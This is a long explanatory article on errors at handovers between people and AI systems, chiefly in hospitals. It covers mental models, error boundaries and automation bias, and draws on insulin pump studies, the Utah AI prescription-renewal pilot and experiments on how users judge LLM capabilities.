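# Human-AI handover errors when users do not understand what an AI system can do

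## Handovers between people and AI systems

A human-AI handover occurs when a person passes a task, a decision or control to an AI system, or when the system passes it back to a person. Designers plan some handovers, such as a pump alarm that calls a nurse. Others are unplanned, as when a doctor signs a summary that a model drafted. Errors get through a handover when the person is wrong about what the system can do.

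In an invented example, a patient in intensive care receives insulin from an infusion pump that sets its own rate from blood sugar readings. A doctor injects a steroid, a drug that raises blood sugar for several hours. The pump has no connection to the drug chart, so it responds to the rising readings only by giving more insulin. When it reaches its maximum rate, it sounds an alarm and passes control to the nurse. The nurse knows about the steroid but believes that the pump adjusts for every drug on the chart. She therefore attributes the high readings to a worsening infection and leaves the insulin at the pump's last rate. When the steroid wears off, the patient's blood sugar falls dangerously low between two readings.

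The pump worked and its alarm sounded when it should have, but the nurse was wrong about what the pump could do. *Human factors challenges for the safe use of artificial intelligence* (Sujan, Furniss and colleagues, 2019) describes the hazard behind such a case. If nobody documents a drug and communicates it to an autonomous pump, the pump operates as if the patient never received it.

### How it differs from a shift handover

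Hospitals have long treated handover, usually meaning handover between clinicians, as a safety-critical task. Lynn (2019), in *Artificial intelligence systems for complex decision-making in acute care medicine*, argues that any step that moves care from one caregiver to another is a handover, even if the first caregiver is a computer. His example is a program that reports only that it has detected sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, with a severity score of 20. A doctor who handed over a patient in those words would have made a communication error. The next doctor needs to know which laboratory values are changing, how fast, and how they have changed since treatment began, and Lynn calls a handover without this information blind.

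More detail in the message would solve part of this, but in a shift handover the receiver also talks back. Clinicians often structure the message with a protocol such as SBAR (situation, background, assessment, recommendation), and the conversation around it lets each side check the other. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues, 2019), a review for the US defence research agency DARPA, describes how members of human teams maintain common ground, the knowledge and assumptions they share, by watching one another for signs that it is breaking down and repairing it. If the incoming nurse remarks that the pump will take care of the steroid, the outgoing nurse can correct the mistake, but the pump cannot.

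Conversational software has so far closed this gap only unreliably. *Shared Understanding in Human–AI Teams* (Lindley, Burlin and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of dialogue in which large language models (LLMs, AI systems trained on text that produce text in reply to a prompt) made fewer clarifications and acknowledgements than people did, and their replies appeared to presume common ground. *The Collaboration Gap in Human-AI Work* (Vishwarupe, Jirotka and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 16 designers, developers and AI practitioners. It identifies a recurrent pattern of back-and-forth work in which the user has to infer what went wrong, supply the missing assumptions and steer the LLM back. The interviewees also described partial remedies, such as asking the model to restate its assumptions before it goes on. Software can therefore help to expose a misunderstanding when somebody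 has arranged for it to do so, but the user cannot assume that it will. None of this evidence comes from clinical work.

The same holds when work goes from the person to the system. A locum doctor who receives a task outside her training can say so. Some AI systems can do something similar, called deferral, in which the system passes a case to a person when it estimates that the person would do better. Deferral protects only against the failures that this estimate picks up. The pump in the example gave up control because it had reached its maximum rate, but it was not designed to detect that it lacked the drug chart.

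### Mental models and error boundaries

The nurse acted on her mental model of the pump. A mental model is what a user believes about a system and uses to predict how it will behave. *The role of shared mental models in human-AI teams* (2022), a theoretical review, describes mental models as simplifications that people make because modern systems are too complex to understand in full. A false mental model can still be useful. In one of the review's examples, people with a wrong idea of how a calculator works press the clear key far more often than they need to, but still get the right answers. The false part of a mental model does harm only when it bears on a case that the system gets wrong.

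*Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) describes a system's errors and a user's trust in it as two functions. In its example, a doctor decides whether to place a patient in a costly outpatient programme. She is advised by a classifier (a program that sorts cases into categories), which uses the patient's data, x, to predict readmission to hospital and give a recommendation, h(x). The error boundary separates the cases the classifier gets right from those it gets wrong. It is a function f that takes the pair (x, h(x)) and returns "true" if the recommendation is correct and "false" if it is not. The doctor's mental model is a second function, m, which returns "true" for the cases in which she trusts the classifier. It works on x′, the features she can see, which may differ from x. For example, she may know that a patient does not take his tablets, which the records omit, while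 the classifier may have newer test results. She accepts bad advice when m is true and f is false, and rejects good advice when m is false and f is true.

Bansal and colleagues warn against confusing a program's error boundary, which separates the cases it gets right from those it gets wrong, with its decision boundary, which separates the patients for whom it recommends one action from those for whom it recommends the other. Their hypothetical classifier always errs for young patients with low blood pressure and never for anyone else. A doctor who knows this can tell every time whether to accept the advice, even if she has no idea how the program arrives at it. A doctor who knows only how the program weighs age against blood pressure can predict its recommendations but not its errors, because the errors also depend on what is true of the patients.

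For a handover, people need to know when the system fails. Knowing how it works inside is useful insofar as it helps them predict failures, which it sometimes does. For example, the nurse could have predicted the failure from knowing that the pump was built without a link to the drug chart.

An overall accuracy figure is a poor substitute for knowing which cases an AI system gets wrong. If a manufacturer correctly states that a system is right in 95 cases out of 100, the statement is perfectly calibrated, meaning that the stated chance of being right matches how often the system is right. But it does not improve the user's discrimination, which is how well she tells the cases the system gets wrong from those it gets right. Sujan and colleagues make the related point that, in clinical use, reliability figures alone do not predict what will happen when a clinician faces an output that may be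 inaccurate.

There is some direct evidence that knowing where a system fails helps. In three experiments, *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) found that people working with an AI system could do better when they received descriptions of how it performed on particular groups of cases. The benefit depended on how obvious the failures already were and on whether people could correct an output once they knew it was wrong. The effect of different error patterns is less settled. *Navigating AI Errors* (2026) reports that little earlier research had compared them.

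### Why users must also judge themselves

A user who can spot that an AI system's output is wrong may still be unable to correct it. Suppose that on some rare type of scan the system is right 70 times in 100 and a junior doctor, working alone, is right 60 times. Even if she knows exactly how weak the system is on these scans, she would get more of them wrong by overriding it every time than by accepting its answers. Bansal and colleagues avoided this difficulty in their experiments by giving participants a button that supplied the right answer whenever they chose not to trust the system, an option that doctors on hospital wards don't have.

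Holstein and Satzger (2025), in *Development of Mental Models in Human-AI Collaboration*, account for this difficulty in a framework of three mental models. The first is of the domain, and covers what the data represent and what causes what. The second is of the system's information processing, and covers how it turns inputs into recommendations and when those are reliable. The third, which they call complementarity awareness, is the user's understanding of where her abilities exceed the system's and where they fall short.

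Their example is an engineer who uses an AI system to look for anomalies in a manufacturing process. The system flags a sudden drop in temperature followed by a slow rise. She recognises which pattern set off the alert because she has a model of how the system processes data. She also has a model of the domain, so she recognises that someone probably opened a window in winter, which has no bearing on quality. She can dismiss the alert with confidence because she is aware that the system lacks this knowledge. The nurse in the opening case had a model of the domain, since she knew what steroids do. But her model of the pump's processing was wrong, so she didn't realise what information it lacked. She thought the pump had already used the fact that she was best placed to supply.

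Holstein and Satzger derived the framework from existing theory and have not tested its propositions. It is still useful for asking which belief was wrong, because different mistaken beliefs need different remedies. To improve complementarity awareness, Holstein and Satzger propose feedback on performance, citing research showing that people often misjudge their own ability when unaided. Even a good description of the system's limits would not correct that misjudgement.

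### Over-reliance, under-reliance and automation bias

Over-reliance means accepting a system's output, or its lack of output, when the system is wrong. Sujan and colleagues cite a study in which clinicians who were not cardiologists interpreted electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity) with computer support. When the computer's classification was incorrect, their accuracy fell from 56% to 48%. Under-reliance means rejecting or ignoring an output that is right. In the readmission example, the doctor discards a correct recommendation, and a patient who needed the programme goes without it.

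Appropriate reliance means accepting the output when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. The engineer relies appropriately if she dismisses the open-window alert and acts on the next one, which is real. The standard is strict because it judges each decision by the correct answer. Someone who always accepts advice that is right 99 times in 100 over-relies in the one case where it is wrong, even though accepting it may have been sensible.

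Automation bias is the tendency to favour an automated suggestion over other evidence. It produces errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which they fail to act because no alert came. Both occur in electronic prescribing. In a study that Sujan and colleagues describe, decision support reduced prescribing errors when it worked, but errors rose by about a third when it gave wrong advice or missed a problem.

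Over-reliance describes what happened in a particular case, and automation bias and a false mental model are two possible causes. An observer can find it hard to tell these causes apart. People can also over-rely on a system after being told its limits. Sujan and colleagues report a study in which researchers told 49 experienced drivers about the limits of a partly self-driving car and had them use it on a 30-minute commute for a week. By the end, most of the drivers had stopped watching the road and were spending about 80% of the time on their phones or reading.

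### Shared mental models

In research on human teams, a team has a shared mental model when its members hold similar beliefs about the task, the equipment, one another and how they will interact, so that each can anticipate what the others will do. Researchers measure this similarity by getting members to reveal their mental models, which is called elicitation, and comparing the answers. *The role of shared mental models in human-AI teams* cites a field study of 71 military combat teams in which similarity predicted performance. Because members can agree and all be wrong, many studies also measure accuracy against an expert or some other correct baseline.

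Researchers disagree about whether a person and a piece of software can share a mental model. Some say they do if both would answer the same questions about the task and the team in the same way, regardless of their internal workings. The 2022 review raises several difficulties. An AI system built for one task generally has no model of the people who use it, so that part of its model cannot be compared with theirs. Some robotics researchers have used the term "shared mental model" for something inside a single robot, although it originally meant an overlap between team members. The review also found no version of the concept for human-AI teams that had been quantitatively linked to better team performance.

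Part of this is out of date, since an LLM can at least answer questions about what its user wants. But its later actions may not match its answers. Lindley and colleagues say that an LLM agent "understands" only in an operational sense, and they distinguish between human mental models, machine representations, and whether the resulting actions are compatible.

Much of the dispute does not need to be settled for handovers. According to the review, when the software's behaviour is fixed, there is a correct set of expectations for the person to adopt, so researchers can measure how accurate the person's expectations are. This applies to the pump, which would not adapt to what the nurse expected.

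### From control rooms to hospitals

These problems came up in industry long before modern AI. In *Ironies of Automation*, a paper mainly about process plants, Bainbridge (1983) observed that designers who try to eliminate human operators as unreliable still leave them the tasks the designers could not automate, usually monitoring the automatic system and taking over when something goes wrong. But manual skill fades without use, and operators tend to take over when the process is already behaving abnormally and needs more skill than usual. Operators who have not been controlling the process also lack a current sense of its state. Bainbridge noted that manual operators sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get one.

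Monitoring is also hard, because people cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which very little happens. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) restates Bainbridge's point that an unskilled monitor would not know what to look for and would be useless if a takeover became necessary. Automatic control can also hide a failure by compensating for it until the trend is beyond control, as the insulin pump did with the steroid. Bainbridge concluded that automatic systems should fail obviously, and that the most successful ones, which rarely need intervention, may require the greatest investment in training. Her paper argues from other people's studies and from experience of plants, and reports no experiment of its own. It mostly concerns the operator's knowledge of the process. The error boundary concerns knowledge of the automation itself, which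 she discusses more briefly.

Human factors researchers came to use the term "automation surprises" for cases in which an automated system does something its operators did not expect. For example, in 1985 an engine failed on a China Airlines Boeing 747 near San Francisco. The autopilot compensated without alerting the pilots, and when they disengaged it, the aircraft rolled and dived out of control. US investigators concluded that the probable cause was the captain's preoccupation with a malfunction and his failure to monitor the instruments. They listed his over-reliance on the autopilot as a contributing factor.

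Researchers in healthcare AI took up the question in 2019. In February, Lynn demanded that an AI system meet at least the standard of a handover between physicians. In November, Sujan and colleagues objected that many published studies focused on the technology, often by comparing an algorithm with clinicians on one narrow task, although in practice clinical teams would work alongside it. In a brief communication with no new data, they asked whether human-AI handover needs its own equivalent of SBAR, and how a system should recognise when it needs to hand over and determine what to hand over, how and when.

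## Finding the handover points in a workflow

Preventing handover errors requires knowing where handovers happen, including unplanned ones. Staff create some of these when they adapt their routines to a device, and no manual lists them.

Sujan, Furniss and colleagues (2020), in *Human Factors of Using Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, looked for such problems in a hypothetical insulin pump. Human Reliability Associates, a safety consultancy, worked on the study with NHS Digital, the English health service's technology body, and clinicians at Royal Derby Hospital. The team adapted the car industry's scale of driving automation, which runs from level 0 (none) to level 5 (full). Smart pumps already in use were at level 2 because they could automatically check the patient and the drug. The hypothetical pump was at level 5, and in the study's scenario it treated a 68-year-old with diabetes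 and sepsis. Once barcodes had matched the patient, nurse, prescription and syringe, the pump would start without further confirmation. It would then measure blood sugar continuously and adjust the insulin to the patient's response, within programmed limits.

### Mapping the work

The team mapped how staff gave insulin at the time, looked for human errors in that process, and then mapped it again with the pump included. With a few additions, this becomes a procedure for finding handover points:

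1. Choose a pathway that begins before the system is involved and ends after it. For the pump, this could run from the decision that a patient needs insulin to the moment someone stops the infusion.
2. Record how staff do the work now, by watching and interviewing them as well as reading the protocol. Sujan and colleagues used Hierarchical Task Analysis, which breaks a goal into tasks and the tasks into steps.
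3. Ask what people could get wrong at each step. The team used a method called SHERPA (Systematic Human Error Reduction and Prediction Approach), which prompts the analyst with types of error, such as leaving out a check.
4. Draw the map again with the AI system in it.
5. Mark each step at which a task, a decision or control changes hands. Compare the two maps and also mark each step that people have dropped or shortened because the system is there.
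6. Beside each mark, write down who receives the work and what that person must believe about the system.
7. Check the map with the people who do the work, and redraw it whenever the system or its supervision changes.

The comparison in step 5 reveals handovers that nobody planned. For example, a nurse who adjusts insulin by hand also looks at the patient each time. If the pump takes over the adjusting, those checks on the patient may stop too. Guidance from the University of York warns that clinicians may then lose track of the situation, as Bainbridge said of plant operators.

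A consultant anaesthetist, an intensive care nurse and a pharmacist took part in the pump analysis, and the team interviewed ten more clinicians. All of them were imagining a future device, so the study can suggest where errors might arise but can't show how often they would.

### Five kinds of handover

A person has to take over when a system stops managing a task, such as when an insulin pump's alarm calls a nurse. The nurse needs to know what the system has been doing and what it will do next, including whether it is still delivering insulin.

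A handover occurs when the system gives advice and a person makes the decision. For example, a doctor who consults a readmission classifier needs an accurate idea of its error boundary.

A handover occurs when a person receives a finished draft from the system to sign. Approving the draft is much quicker than correcting it, so the signer may never form her own view. She needs to know what material the system used and what it tends to leave out or make up.

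A handover occurs when a person takes the absence of an alert to mean that nothing is wrong. In one of the team's examples, a septic patient needs tighter control of blood sugar than usual. The pump has managed septic patients before but fails to detect the need this time. The team proposes that the pump explain its decisions and that the clinician be trained in how it can go wrong, so that she spots the discrepancy. That works only if something prompts her to look, and for that she must know that the pump can miss this problem without sounding an alarm.

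A person hands the system a task or question when she starts a pump, types a prompt or requests a prescription. She has to know what the system can do and what information she must supply. In another of the team's examples, a doctor orders insulin verbally and the nurse uses a manual override to start the pump before the electronic order exists. The barcode check then has no prescription to compare with the syringe, and the nurse needs to realise she has lost that protection.

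Steps that are hard to assign to either the AI or the user deserve attention. Suppose the pump's software gives a 70% chance that the patient should move to a different insulin scale. In the team's design, the pump starts the change and displays an "uncertainty marker". A nurse who takes the marker as a request for permission will think the old scale still applies, even though the pump has already started switching to the new one.

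### Four questions to ask at each point

University of York's *Considering human-machine interaction*, a guidance page from the pump project, lists four questions for designers: when to hand over, to whom, what to hand over, and how. In its example, a patient's blood sugar doesn't respond enough to the insulin, and the pump predicts that it will lose control. The pump places an alert on the electronic health record, sounds an alarm and requests that the nurse take over. She can review the reason for the alert, the insulin given so far and a projection of what comes next. Each question also raises a second one about what the nurse must believe for the designer's answer to work.

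The pump could hand over only once it has failed, or warn earlier so that clinicians can prepare. Sujan and colleagues favour what they call a graceful handover, with trigger points that take account of human performance and the clinical situation. Earlier warnings are likely to mean more alarms, and the team recommends borrowing the methods that control rooms use to rank alarms and avoid overloading operators. Whatever the trigger, the nurse must know which problems set it off, because she will assume the others are absent. The example also assumes that the pump can detect its own limits, which is a difficult design problem.

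The nurse is at the bedside and seems the obvious person to receive an alert, but doctors can also see it on the record. A doctor may assume that the nurse is dealing with the alert while the nurse is waiting for a new order. The handover works only if both know who must act.

Handing over the history and projection supplies much of what Lynn found missing from a sepsis score alone. The team recommends working out what information each recipient needs to understand the situation, since a doctor elsewhere in the hospital may need more background than the nurse. Both also need to know which data the projection leaves out. If the pump uses only blood sugar, even a clearly displayed projection will be misleading when the patient was given a steroid injection an hour ago.

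The last question covers the signal and the transfer of control. An audible alarm reaches people nearby, and a text message can reach a doctor who is elsewhere. The York example doesn't specify what happens to the insulin while the nurse reads the history. If she believes the alarm has stopped the infusion and it hasn't, the patient keeps receiving insulin that no one is controlling.

### The same questions for a discharge summary

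The questions also apply when an LLM drafts a document for someone to sign. In a hypothetical hospital, an LLM writes discharge summaries from patients' records, a use that researchers have already tested. On the morning a patient goes home, a cardiologist stops one of her heart drugs and dictates a note, which won't appear in the record until the afternoon. A junior doctor requests the summary at noon. The draft lists the drug as continuing, and the junior doctor signs it.

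The junior doctor chose when this handover happened, and the software drafted from an incomplete record just as it would have from a complete one. The draft went to her because she was on duty, although she had not been present when the cardiologist changed the treatment. It reached her as finished prose, with no sign that a note was missing. When she signed it, she created another handover, to the patient's general practitioner, who may not know that software wrote the text and will probably read it as the junior doctor's own account.

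| Workflow | Question | What happens | What the user must believe correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insulin pump (control returned to a person) | When? | The pump predicts that it will lose control of the blood sugar | Which problems trigger the alarm, and which don't |
| | To whom? | The bedside nurse, with an alert on the shared record | The nurse has to act, and nobody else has taken over |
| | What? | The reason, the insulin history and a projection | The projection covers only the data the pump receives |
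| | How? | An audible alarm and a request to take over | What the pump does with the insulin after the alarm |
| Discharge summary (draft passed for signature) | When? | A doctor requests a draft | A draft will appear even if the record is incomplete |
| | To whom? | The doctor on duty, and then the general practitioner | The signing doctor may be the only person who checks the text |
| | What? | Finished text, without the notes behind it | Which records the model received, and that it may omit things |
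| | How? | Fluent text with a button to sign | Fluent wording is no evidence that a statement is true |

### Why the analysis covers the whole pathway

Testing the drafting software alone would have found no fault in this example, because the summary matched the record it received. The error arose in the handovers between the cardiologist's dictation, the record, the draft and the signature. For a similar reason, Sujan and colleagues analysed the clinicians, the other equipment, the organisation of work and communication with patients as well as the pump.

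The wider view matters because people don't work exactly as protocols prescribe. The clinicians in the pump study described nurses who sometimes give a drug first and ask the doctor for the prescription afterwards, depending on the drug's risk, the urgency and whether a doctor is available. This breaks the rules but helps the unit to run. A pump that wouldn't start without an electronic order could pass every device test and still delay treatment or push nurses into a new workaround. The York guidance therefore includes the manual override, along with reminders to the doctor to complete the order. The team also recommends that new technology leave room for clinicians to build working relationships, which they do partly through conversations like those about missing prescriptions.

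The safety researcher Erik Hollnagel developed the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) to map this variation. The analyst lists the functions in a piece of work, meaning the things that someone or something has to do. Each function has up to six aspects: the input that starts it, its output, the preconditions it needs, the resources it uses, the controls that guide it (such as a protocol), and its timing. Two functions are coupled when the output of one serves as an input, precondition, resource, control or time constraint for the other. The analyst then asks how each function varies on an ordinary day and traces how that variation affects the functions coupled to it. "Resonance" refers to the way small variations that are harmless alone can combine to cause a serious outcome.

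In the insulin pathway, the output of "prescribe insulin" is an order, which is a precondition for "start the infusion". A conventional task analysis would record the steps in that sequence and might class a departure from it as an error. A FRAM model also shows that the order sometimes arrives late and which later steps depend on it. On the ward, any system that uses the order as a trigger or safety check will sometimes receive it late.

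*Using FRAM to explore sources of performance variability in intravenous infusion administration* (Furniss, Nelson and colleagues, 2020) applied the method to infusions in intensive care as part of the pump project. The model covers seven functional areas, according to the abstract in IVTeam's *Applying functional resonance analysis method FRAM to intravenous infusion practices*. Besides giving drugs before a prescription, staff double-checked to different degrees, set priorities among drugs and sometimes used access sites with early signs of infection. Furniss and colleagues regard this variability as necessary where staff face conflicting demands that the system can't easily resolve, and they don't class it as good or bad. The variation in double-checking matters most for a handover map, because a designer who relies on a second nurse to catch the pump's errors may be relying on a check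 that is sometimes brief. FRAM doesn't give the probability of an error, and the quality of its model depends on how well staff describe their work.

### Testing the map on Utah's prescription pilot

A pilot in Utah shows how many handovers a formal workflow can miss. Doctronic, a health technology company, uses an AI system to renew prescriptions for people with long-term conditions, and the state has agreed not to enforce certain licensing rules against it for 12 months. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* described the program as working without physician involvement, but said doctors were reviewing the first 250 prescriptions in each class of medication. In practice, physicians have had to approve every renewal, and Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026) reported in October that they still did. The pilot's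 design allows much less supervision later.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025, describes the planned workflow. The patient proves her identity, photographs the label or pill bottle, and answers questions about side effects, other drugs, allergies and changes in her health. The system checks her prescription against Surescripts, an electronic record of dispensed drugs. It proposes a renewal if the case meets its guidelines and passes the case to a physician if it detects complexity or conflicting information. The patient or pharmacist can also request a physician.

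Several handover points are easy to mark. The patient gives the system a task, a physician receives a renewal to approve, and difficult cases return to human control. But the physician's role changes during the pilot. For the first 250 patients, the agreement requires a physician to approve each renewal before it reaches the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, physicians review each decision afterwards, and from then on they review 5–10% of renewals a month. After most members of Utah's medical board called for the pilot's suspension, the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) stated that the system must prove consistently safe before review moves to the next phase.

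The pharmacist's position changes too, even if her screen looks the same. The agreement requires Doctronic to identify renewals as AI-generated. At first, a physician has approved each renewal with that label, but in the second phase no physician has approved it when it arrives. A pharmacist used to the first phase could easily keep assuming that someone had checked. The prescriber's name may encourage this assumption, even though the agreement doesn't require the named prescriber to have had any contact with the patient.

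TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that in the first five months, the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%. Physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals. For the remaining 9%, or between six and seven of every 100 requests, they wanted more information, such as laboratory results. If the system performed the same way in the second phase, the renewals that needed more information would reach the pharmacy before a physician saw them. In the third phase, physicians would review a random sample of 10%, so they would never see nine out of ten of these renewals.

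The 91% is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the physicians judged the renewals on information that the AI system had gathered. They could catch a poor judgement but might miss a fact that the system never obtained. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) lists blood tests, blood pressure readings, a new diagnosis of kidney disease and a recent pregnancy as information that a dispensing record may lack. A hospital may also have stopped a drug that still looks active in the dispensing data.

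Each gap marks a handover that the workflow doesn't show. A hospital doctor who stops a drug may believe that her note will end the supply, but the system doesn't receive the note. The patient may assume that it does, and so not mention the change. The workflow ends at the pharmacy and leaves out the doctor who first prescribed the drug. It has no step for informing her, and she may take the patient's absence to mean that all is well. She may also have used the visit that the system replaces to check the patient's blood pressure. The agreement caps the number of renewals a patient can have before seeing a clinician again, which limits how long such a mistake can last.

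The Office replies that ordinary renewals are often no better informed, because covering doctors clear queues of requests with little individual review and pharmacists in most states can dispense some refills from the dispensing history alone. But it concedes that missing records matter most in long-term illness, which is what the pilot is for. It also relies on a drug list that excludes medicines needing routine laboratory monitoring, yet the same memorandum proposes blood tests as a condition for renewing one diuretic and three drugs that affect clotting. The list had evidently not removed every case where the missing information matters.

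The memorandum recommends that Doctronic encourage patients to share their health records or accept a free telehealth appointment, and record why some decline. For the clotting drugs, it proposes asking about bleeding, new medicines and planned procedures before each renewal. Any "yes" would send the case to a physician. These questions make some hidden handovers visible, if patients know the answers.

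About three months into the pilot, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. This is reassuring about obvious failures, but less so about cases such as a drug being renewed after a hospital had stopped it, because the patient and the company might both miss the error.

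Utah has since approved similar systems. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026) reports that prescriptions from an acne app will carry a clinician's name although no person writes them. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) describes another pilot, August AI, which will let patients get refills without contacting the original prescriber. August AI, too, checks requests against Surescripts, so a map of its handovers would need to include the original prescriber and any hospital doctor who might have changed the treatment.

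## Why users misjudge what a system can do

Even competent nurses and doctors can misjudge what a system can do, because few users ever get a full account of its errors. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019) notes that users develop their mental models through limited interaction with the system. An update can suddenly make even an accurate mental model wrong. Users fill the gaps with what they know about people, what others tell them and the outcomes they happen to see. Experiments have found that users make mistakes with each of these sources. They have also found that some error boundaries are hard for anyone to learn, and that experts can misjudge how much a system's output adds to what they already know.

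### Generalising from one task to another

A junior doctor who can interpret a difficult heart tracing can almost certainly add up a fluid chart. People routinely make inferences like this about colleagues, and they are usually right. The same inference can fail with an LLM, which may do the difficult task correctly and get the simple one wrong.

*Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) uses the term "human generalization function" for how people infer from a model's answer to one question whether it will answer another correctly. Before a user has seen any answers from a model f, she has a belief b(x | f) about how likely it is to answer question x correctly. After she sees its answer to a different question, x′, her belief becomes b(x | x′, f). The difference between the two beliefs is how far she has generalised from x′ to x.

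Users' beliefs about what a system can do matter because users choose what to hand over. Let h(x | f) be the share of a user's questions to model f that are x, and let t(x, f(x)) be 1 when the model's answer f(x) is right and 0 when it is wrong. The model's accuracy in use is the sum of h(x | f) × t(x, f(x)) over all questions. A benchmark fixes the questions in advance, so its score leaves out the effect of the user's choices.

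Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with two imaginary models. One can do only arithmetic, and the other can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but, oddly, not single-variable calculus. A user who tries the first model soon sees its limits and gives it only arithmetic. A user who tries the second concludes that it is good at mathematics and gives it all three kinds of question. If each kind comes up 100 times, the first user gets 100 right answers and no wrong ones, while the second gets 200 right and 100 wrong, even though the second model can do everything the first can.

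To find out how people generalise, the researchers took 16,347 questions from two standard tests of LLMs, covering 79 tasks that ranged from school chemistry and law to logic puzzles. Each respondent in an online survey estimated how likely an unnamed LLM was to answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered another question, and then could revise the estimate. People didn't revise their estimates for most randomly drawn pairs of questions, so the researchers trained BERT, a small language model, to find pairs that would change people's estimates, and concentrated on those. They collected 18,972 examples.

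The revisions were fairly predictable from the text of the two questions and whether the first answer was right. Using these, BERT predicted which pairs would change a belief with a score of 0.81, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Wrong answers had more effect than right ones. BERT's predicted probability of a revision averaged 0.46 after a wrong answer and 0.32 after a right one. In some examples, failure on an easy question made people doubt the model on a hard one, while success on the easy question changed little. One respondent explained, "This question is just math, it should know".

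Such reasoning works better for people than for LLMs, according to a small experiment in the same paper. Respondents saw answers to chemistry and logic questions without knowing whether a person or an LLM had written them, and predicted how the same source would do on another question. When the source was a person, respondents' confidence tended to match how often that person was right. The link was less clear for LLMs. The human answers came from only 15 people, so the experiment is weak evidence for a general claim. The largest Llama 2 model illustrates how such reasoning can fail. It worked out a quantity in economics correctly and then failed at basic arithmetic. It also kept track of football players who swapped positions, but got an almost identically worded problem wrong.

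Vafa and colleagues then compared the predicted beliefs with the actual performance of eight LLMs, scoring the match from 0 to 1 for users with different standards. For a user who would hand over any question on which she was more than 50% confident the model would be right, GPT-4 scored highest, at 0.569. For a user who required 99% confidence, as a doctor might for a drug dose, GPT-4 scored lowest, at 0.379, and Alpaca, a much weaker model, scored highest, at 0.392. At the 99% standard, a wrong answer counts 99 times as much as a right one, so the score depends almost entirely on how much people doubt the model on the questions it gets wrong. The predicted doubt was slightly lower for GPT-4's errors than for Alpaca's.

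The paper concludes that more capable models can do worse when mistakes are costly, but the difference was only about one hundredth, and GPT-4 still ranked first at a standard of 90%. The beliefs were also estimated by BERT, and none came from people who had worked with GPT-4 for long. The eight models have since been superseded, and people may have changed their habits as they got to know LLMs, as the paper acknowledges. However, later research has found a more general form of the same mistake: people expect an AI system's abilities to rise and fall together. The doctor who signs discharge summaries may therefore assume from a skilful account of a complicated admission that the drug list is right too.

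### Descriptions and marketing

Many users form an opinion of an AI system before they first use it, from a test score or a sales pitch. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) tested whether use corrects that opinion. They gave each of 162 participants in the United States one of six LLMs, three from the GPT family and three from the Claude family. Beforehand, each participant saw a page with a model's name, release year and scores for reasoning, speed and creativity. For a third of the participants, the page described the model they were about to use. Another third, the "oversold" group, read about a stronger model from the same family, and the "undersold" group read about a weaker one. Participants then used the model for three tasks: recreating a picture, writing to an employer, and making up funny phrases from sets of initials.

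At the start, the oversold group rated the model's intelligence at 5.46 out of 7 on average and the undersold group at 4.79. The two groups' ratings of usefulness and ease of use were closer, at 4.21 and 3.96 out of 5. After the tasks, the oversold group had lowered its ratings and the undersold group had raised them, but Morabito and colleagues report that a smaller gap remained.

It's hard to tell how much of the gap remained after use, because the paper gives neither the groups' average ratings at that point nor a test of the difference between them. The paper's account of the procedure also places the first questionnaire before the description page, while its analysis treats the answers as a reaction to that page. If that account is right, the page can't have caused the initial gap. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence than its title suggests. It does show that working with the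 system changed people's opinions, so it would be too strong to conclude that use does not correct expectations. Each participant took part in only one session, so it is unknown whether a few months of use would close the rest of the gap.

Participants who produced better work did not raise their ratings of the model by a detectable amount. The standardised coefficients were −0.01 for usefulness and 0.11 for intelligence, on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means that two measures rise in step. Ratings were much more strongly related to whether the model had met participants' expectations (0.47 and 0.50) and to growth in their confidence that they could do the tasks with it (0.47 and 0.36). These results need some caution because GPT-5 graded the work and agreed only modestly with human graders, although they agreed no better with one another. Noisy grades would hide some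 of the real connection between quality and opinion. Still, users can evidently be pleased or disappointed with a model without having learned which of its outputs were bad.

The description had no detectable effect on the quality of the work, which depended on the model's real capability, but it was associated with differences in how people worked. In the task with initials, oversold participants sent more messages, and shorter ones, than undersold participants, and the phrases they submitted were about twice as close to the model's own wording (0.32 against 0.17, where 1 is identical). Borrowing a joke from a model is harmless, but a doctor who barely edits a draft because a vendor has praised the software leaves the draft's mistakes in. Morabito and colleagues point out that in their tasks the model produced the output however people prompted it. When a user has to accept or reject a recommendation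 instead, as in the readmission example, misplaced trust affects the result directly.

Explanations of an AI's output can also inflate users' expectations. Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025) had 257 medical students make 3,855 diagnostic decisions with AI advice. Explanations raised accuracy by 6.3 percentage points when the advice was right and lowered it by 4.9 points when it was wrong. The students treated AI advice with explanations as 15.2 points more accurate than it was. The researchers attribute this to the explanations being equally persuasive whether the advice was right or wrong.

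### Error boundaries that are hard to learn

Even a user with no preconceptions may be unable to work out when a system fails. Bansal and colleagues studied two relevant properties of the error boundary. Parsimony is how simply someone could describe the errors. Their hypothetical classifier, which fails for young patients with low blood pressure, has a parsimonious boundary because two conditions cover every error. The description would be much longer if the classifier also failed for older patients on any of three drugs, unless they had kidney disease. Stochasticity is how inconsistent the errors are among cases that fit the same description. A classifier that failed for only half of young patients with low blood pressure would have a more stochastic boundary.

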